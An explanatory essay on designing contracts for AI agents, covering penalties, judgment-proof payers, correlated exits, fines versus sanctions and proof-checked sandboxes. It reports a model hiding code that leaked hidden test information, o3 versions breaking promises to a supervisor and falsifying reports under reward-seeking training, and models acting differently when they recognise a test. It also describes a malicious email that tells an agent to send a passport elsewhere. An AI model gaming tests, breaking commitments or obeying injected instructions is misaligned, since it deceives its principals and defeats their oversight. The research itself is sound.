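A penalty for breach deters an agent only if the other side notices the breach, traces it to the right party and convinces whoever judges the dispute. The payer must also have the money, and the payment must affect the agent's choices.

Suppose a buyer notices 90% of breaches, traces 90% of those to the right firm and wins 90% of the resulting disputes. A $2,000 penalty then costs a breacher about $1,460 on average, and raising it to about $2,740 would bring the average back to $2,000. This works against a supplier whose breaches are random, but a capable optimizer would learn which breaches go unnoticed and commit only those. If some batches of parts go into storage and nobody tests them, no penalty is large enough to protect them.

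Leaving openly avoids most of these problems because the agent reports its own exit, but the contract then has to make lying more expensive than leaving. Suppose a contract lets a shop leave for $2,000, or for free if its machine breaks down. If the buyer can disprove a false breakdown claim 60% of the time, the penalty for a disproved claim must exceed $3,333 for lying to cost more on average than leaving.

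### Payers with too little to lose

A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything a court says it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such a party takes on too many risky activities and takes too little care in them.

Suppose the machine shop is a company that passes its profits to its owner and never keeps more than $500. A $2,000 penalty costs it only $500, so it leaves for any offer above $10,500, even though leaving wastes money unless the offer is above $12,000. Raising the penalty would not change this. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes parties who cannot pay from parties who escape being caught, which earlier writers had treated as one problem. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of being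 caught, but not for an inability to pay.

An agent with many contracts can exploit this. Suppose a firm has $10,000 and 50 contracts, each with a $2,000 penalty, and would gain $300 by breaking any one of them. If it breaks one, it loses $1,700 overall. If it breaks all 50, it gains $15,000 and owes $100,000 in penalties. But if its owner has already taken out the gains, the firm can pay only the $10,000 it has, and the owner comes out $5,000 ahead.

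Insurance is a possible remedy, but a party with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the party with $30,000 insures itself for $100,000, 70% of the premium covers losses it would never have had to pay. The law could require insurance, but Shavell expects this to make parties more careful only if insurers can observe how careful each party is. Otherwise the insured party may be less careful than before, because its own assets are no longer at risk. Insurance also suits accidents better than deliberate exits, since an agent could buy it just before leaving the contract.

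Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best requirement is lower than the full harm a party might cause. If an activity has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, the expected harm is $10,000. Someone who would gain $20,000 from the activity should take part, but a $1,000,000 asset requirement would exclude them if they had less than that.

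Requiring a separate deposit for each contract is the most direct remedy for the firm with 50 contracts, because the firm could not use the same money twice. A cap on the firm's total open penalties, like the one Baxi proposes, would also work if it were no higher than the firm's assets. Courts could also make the owner pay. According to Shavell, extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets and can control what happens. An owner who gives the agent its instructions usually has that control.

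### Keeping only the letter of the contract

An agent can also avoid a penalty by doing only what the contract says. Suppose the shop can cut its costs from $7,000 to $5,000 by making parts that pass the agreed test but wear out early, so they are worth only $8,000 to the buyer. The shop's gain rises from $3,000 to $5,000. The buyer loses $2,000 instead of gaining $2,000, and is owed nothing because the shop has not broken the contract.

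AI models already do something similar in tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

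The buyer could add a test for wear, but an optimizer would then look for another defect that the tests miss. Holding back some of the payment until the buyer has used the parts is probably better. If a month of use exposes bad parts half the time, holding back more than $4,000 removes the shop's $2,000 gain from making them. But this also makes an honest shop wait for its money and gives a dishonest buyer a reason to complain.

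### Making the other side leave

Reluctant decommitment means waiting for the other side to leave. An optimizer might try to speed this up.

Suppose a stranger offers the shop $15,000. The shop would have to pay the buyer $2,000 to leave their contract, but the buyer would have to pay only $500 to leave. The contract allows delivery up to two weeks late, and a two-week delay would cost the buyer $3,000. The shop announces that it will use the full two weeks. The buyer would now lose $1,000 by staying and only $500 by leaving, so it leaves. The shop ends up with $8,500 instead of the $6,000 it would have made by leaving openly. The buyer pays $500 when it should have received $2,000.

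The trick works only if the buyer does not know about the stranger. A buyer that knew would stay in the contract, because the shop would then do better to leave and pay the penalty.

Sending the penalty to a charity instead of the shop would help very little. The shop would no longer collect $500 from the buyer, but it would still avoid paying its own $2,000 penalty. Charging for the delay works better. If the shop owes the buyer $3,000 for delivering two weeks late, the buyer is as well off as with prompt delivery and has no reason to leave. A contract with exit penalties therefore also needs to charge each side for things it can do to make staying unpleasant for the other.

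### Searching for penalties that are too low

In the two-party theory, a penalty that is slightly too low does little harm. That result does not hold if agents can choose their counterparties by looking for such mistakes.

Suppose 100 shops each lose $300 when a buyer drops them. Ninety charge a $300 penalty and ten charge $50 by mistake. The average penalty is $275, close to the actual loss, but an agent that compares cancellation terms will sign only with the ten shops that charge $50. As in the earlier example, a buyer facing a $50 penalty will sign with five of them and drop four. If many buyers' agents do this, those ten shops will suffer nearly all the cancellations.

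Shops that notice their losses will raise their penalties, so a marketplace can help by showing each shop what its cancellations have cost. It could also set a minimum penalty based on the losses it has recorded. The problem is worse if many shops let the same AI model choose their penalties, because they may all make the same mistake, and an optimizer that finds it at one shop can exploit it at the others.

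### When copies leave together

A penalty that covers the loss from one exit may fall far short when many agents leave at once. Suppose a food manufacturer buys from 50 small suppliers whose agents all run on the same model. Replacing one supplier costs the manufacturer $2,000, so each contract has a $2,000 penalty. Then prices rise elsewhere, and 40 agents leave within a minute. The manufacturer cannot replace that many suppliers and has to close for a week.

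| | One supplier leaves | Forty leave at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers' gain before penalties | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Manufacturer's loss before penalties | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Penalties paid | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Change in everyone's total | +$1,000 | −$380,000 |

The agents can leave together without conspiring if they receive the same news and reason about it in the same way. Raising every penalty to $12,500 would cover the manufacturer's loss when 40 leave, but it would also prevent nearly all of the useful single exits.

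The contracts could instead raise the penalty each time another supplier leaves, but this gives every agent a reason to leave before the others do, as in a bank run. A notice period avoids this rush. The manufacturer could collect all the requests it receives in a day, release only as many suppliers as it can replace, and let the suppliers bid for release so that the ones with the most to gain can leave.

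No single supplier can solve this problem, because none can see what the others are about to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a wider class of failures between agents that no single organization's controls can address, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. The manufacturer can at least spread its purchases across suppliers whose agents run on different models, if it can find out which models they use.

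### Whose choices the penalty changes

The principal pays the penalty, but the agent decides whether to withdraw from the contract. A penalty changes that decision only if the agent's instructions or training make it take the payment into account.

Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to get the lowest price for each item, and pays cancellation fees from a separate budget. The agent has a contract to buy parts for $10,000 and finds the same parts for $9,900. It cancels the contract to save $100, and the firm pays the counterparty a $2,000 penalty. The agent has followed its instructions, but the firm is $1,900 worse off. The firm will probably correct the instructions once it sees the bill, although an agent that signs hundreds of contracts an hour could incur many such penalties first.

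Training matters as well as instructions. Models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their work and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Højmark and colleagues tested whether this training makes a model's behavior depend on what it predicts the grader will reward.

Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

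| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded more strongly than the early one in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The researchers see this as evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, a tendency to do whatever the model expects its grader to reward.

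This is indirect evidence about penalties. Nobody in the experiment lost money, and the versions tested were not finished products. But the evidence suggests that a contract's penalty may have little effect on a reward-seeking agent unless the agent expects the payment to lower its score. Developers could train agents on simulated deals and subtract penalties from the score. They would also have to subtract the harm from unnoticed breaches, or the training would reward agents for hiding breaches.

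Such an agent is hard to test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test and chose the answer they expected to score well. An agent might therefore keep every contract in its principal's trial runs and behave differently in a real market. The ContractSim agents broke far fewer contracts when their prompts mentioned lost future business, which is encouraging, but a simulation cannot rule out different behavior in a real market.

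### Pricing a breach or forbidding it

Some acts are better forbidden than priced, but the analysis so far assumes that a contract should put a price on leaving. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), as summarized in the magazine *Regulation* (1985), defines a price as money a person pays for doing something permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing something forbidden. A price rises gradually with the amount of harm, while a sanction jumps as soon as someone does what is forbidden and may depend on whether they meant to.

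Officials have to measure the harm to set a price well, and they have to know what behavior is right to set a sanction well. Cooter therefore recommends prices when the harm is easier to determine than the right behavior, and sanctions when the reverse is true.

A price is suitable when a shop leaves a contract for parts, because the buyer's loss is fairly easy to estimate and nobody can say beforehand how often the shop ought to leave. Falsely reporting a delivery should carry a sanction instead, because it should never happen. Leaking a customer's data should also carry a sanction, since the harm might be $5,000 or $500,000. If the contract charged $20,000 for a leak, an optimizer would leak the data and pay the charge whenever the data was worth more than that to someone else.

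People sometimes react to a price in ways its designer did not expect. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Four weeks into the study, six of the centers began charging 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per center each week.

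| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini attribute this to an incomplete contract. The centers' contracts gave a closing time but did not mention lateness, so parents could imagine that being late too often might have serious consequences. Parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect, and they remembered this after the centers removed it.

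The fine was also poorly designed as a price, because it was less than a babysitter earned in an hour and it went to the owner, not to the teacher who had to stay late. Fines for late parents have worked as intended elsewhere, so prices don't always backfire.

Experiments on contracts support the same conclusion. In Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach*, 18.6% of participants would break a deal for any profit, while 27.9% refused even the highest payment offered. In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2010) asked people how much money they would need to break an imaginary contract, and found them more willing when the contract stated the damages than when it left them to the law. Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, found in a laboratory experiment that people performed less when the parties had agreed on the damages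 themselves, but not when someone else had imposed them.

This extra willingness is useful if the price covers the other side's loss, because people who would never break a promise also refuse exits that would benefit everyone. But it does harm if the price is too low. A pure optimizer has no reluctance to break a contract in the first place, so stating a price cannot make it less scrupulous. An agent that developers have trained to keep promises may react to a price more like the parents in Haifa did. The contract should therefore say exactly what the fee permits. For example, paying $2,000 releases the shop from delivering the parts but does not permit it to lie about them.

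### Checking each action before it happens

Software can enforce some prohibitions directly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. With each request, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock carries out the request only if a small program accepts the proof.

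In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, accepts only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee. It pays the agency once the agency's agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

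The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The agent then asks for a rating, but the hotel gets a 5, which is too low. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither the commission nor the email's trick affects whether the proof is correct, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect them.

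The proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see and every result the tool's description allows. It must also show that at least one such result exists. Otherwise, an agent could request an action the description does not cover, and "every possible result is safe" would be true only because the description lists no results for that action.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The proof depends on three things that the parties have to trust:

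- the program that checks the proofs
- the rest of the Airlock's software, which both sides can inspect
- the descriptions of what each tool can do in the world

An optimizer would have to attack one of these, or the wording of the contract. Some clauses also depend on a judgment, such as a hotel's rating. The parties agree beforehand on a language model to rate the hotel from photos and reviews, and the first rating is final, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. But the system guarantees only that the recorded rating is at least 7, so a bad hotel could still qualify by faking its reviews. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, enforcement cannot fix a contract whose terms are wrong.

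The system is more flexible than a list of permitted actions, since the agent can spend the budget in any way it can prove safe. But it still refuses some harmless actions. If €100 is left and a payment of €98 could carry a fee of up to €5, the Airlock rejects it, even if the fee is nearly always €1 and a person would take the chance. The parties also have to write any exceptions in advance, which brings back the main difficulty of contingent contracts.

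More importantly, the Airlock can block forbidden actions, but it cannot make the agent do the work. If the agency gets a better job, its agent can stop working on the trip. After 30 days the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. Suppose the trip was worth €450 to them after hotel costs. They have then lost the €150 they would have gained after paying the €300. The agency could deposit €150 at the start, which the Airlock would pay to the family if the agency gave up. Prevention and paid exit therefore work well together, because prevention protects the passport and the deposit covers the lost trip. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system for one agent under one contract, so it does not deal with 40 suppliers leaving at once.

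### Choosing between exit, approval, delay and prevention

Paid exit suits deals in which money can make up for the loss and both sides can estimate that loss beforehand. Contracts for ordinary parts, cloud computing and freight are good candidates. Other deals need a different safeguard, often in addition to an exit price.

| Feature of the deal | Suitable safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| The loss is easy to estimate and to replace | Exit price, with a deposit if the payer may not have the money |
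| The loss could be larger than the principal can afford | Approval by the principal before signing |
| The other side cannot judge the quality until later | Part of the price held back |
| Many similar agents could leave at once | Notice period and a limit on exits per day |
| The act cannot be undone, such as sending a passport | Technical prevention |

If an agent has to ask for approval every time, the principal loses most of the benefit of having an agent. Approval is worth the trouble for a wedding venue or a year's supply of a firm's main material, but not for a box of screws.

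A right to cancel afterwards may be less burdensome than requiring approval, but an agent can sign more contracts than its principal can review within a cancellation window such as the EU's 14 days. If an agent signs 1,000 contracts in an hour and its principal can review 50 a day, the principal will have read only 700 when the window closes. By then, the agent may have used or resold what it bought.

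A short delay before a deal becomes binding suits agents better. For example, a principal could let its agent sign deals under $5,000 immediately, with an exit price in the contract, and hold larger deals for a day. If 2% of 1,000 contracts are above the limit, the principal has 20 to read.
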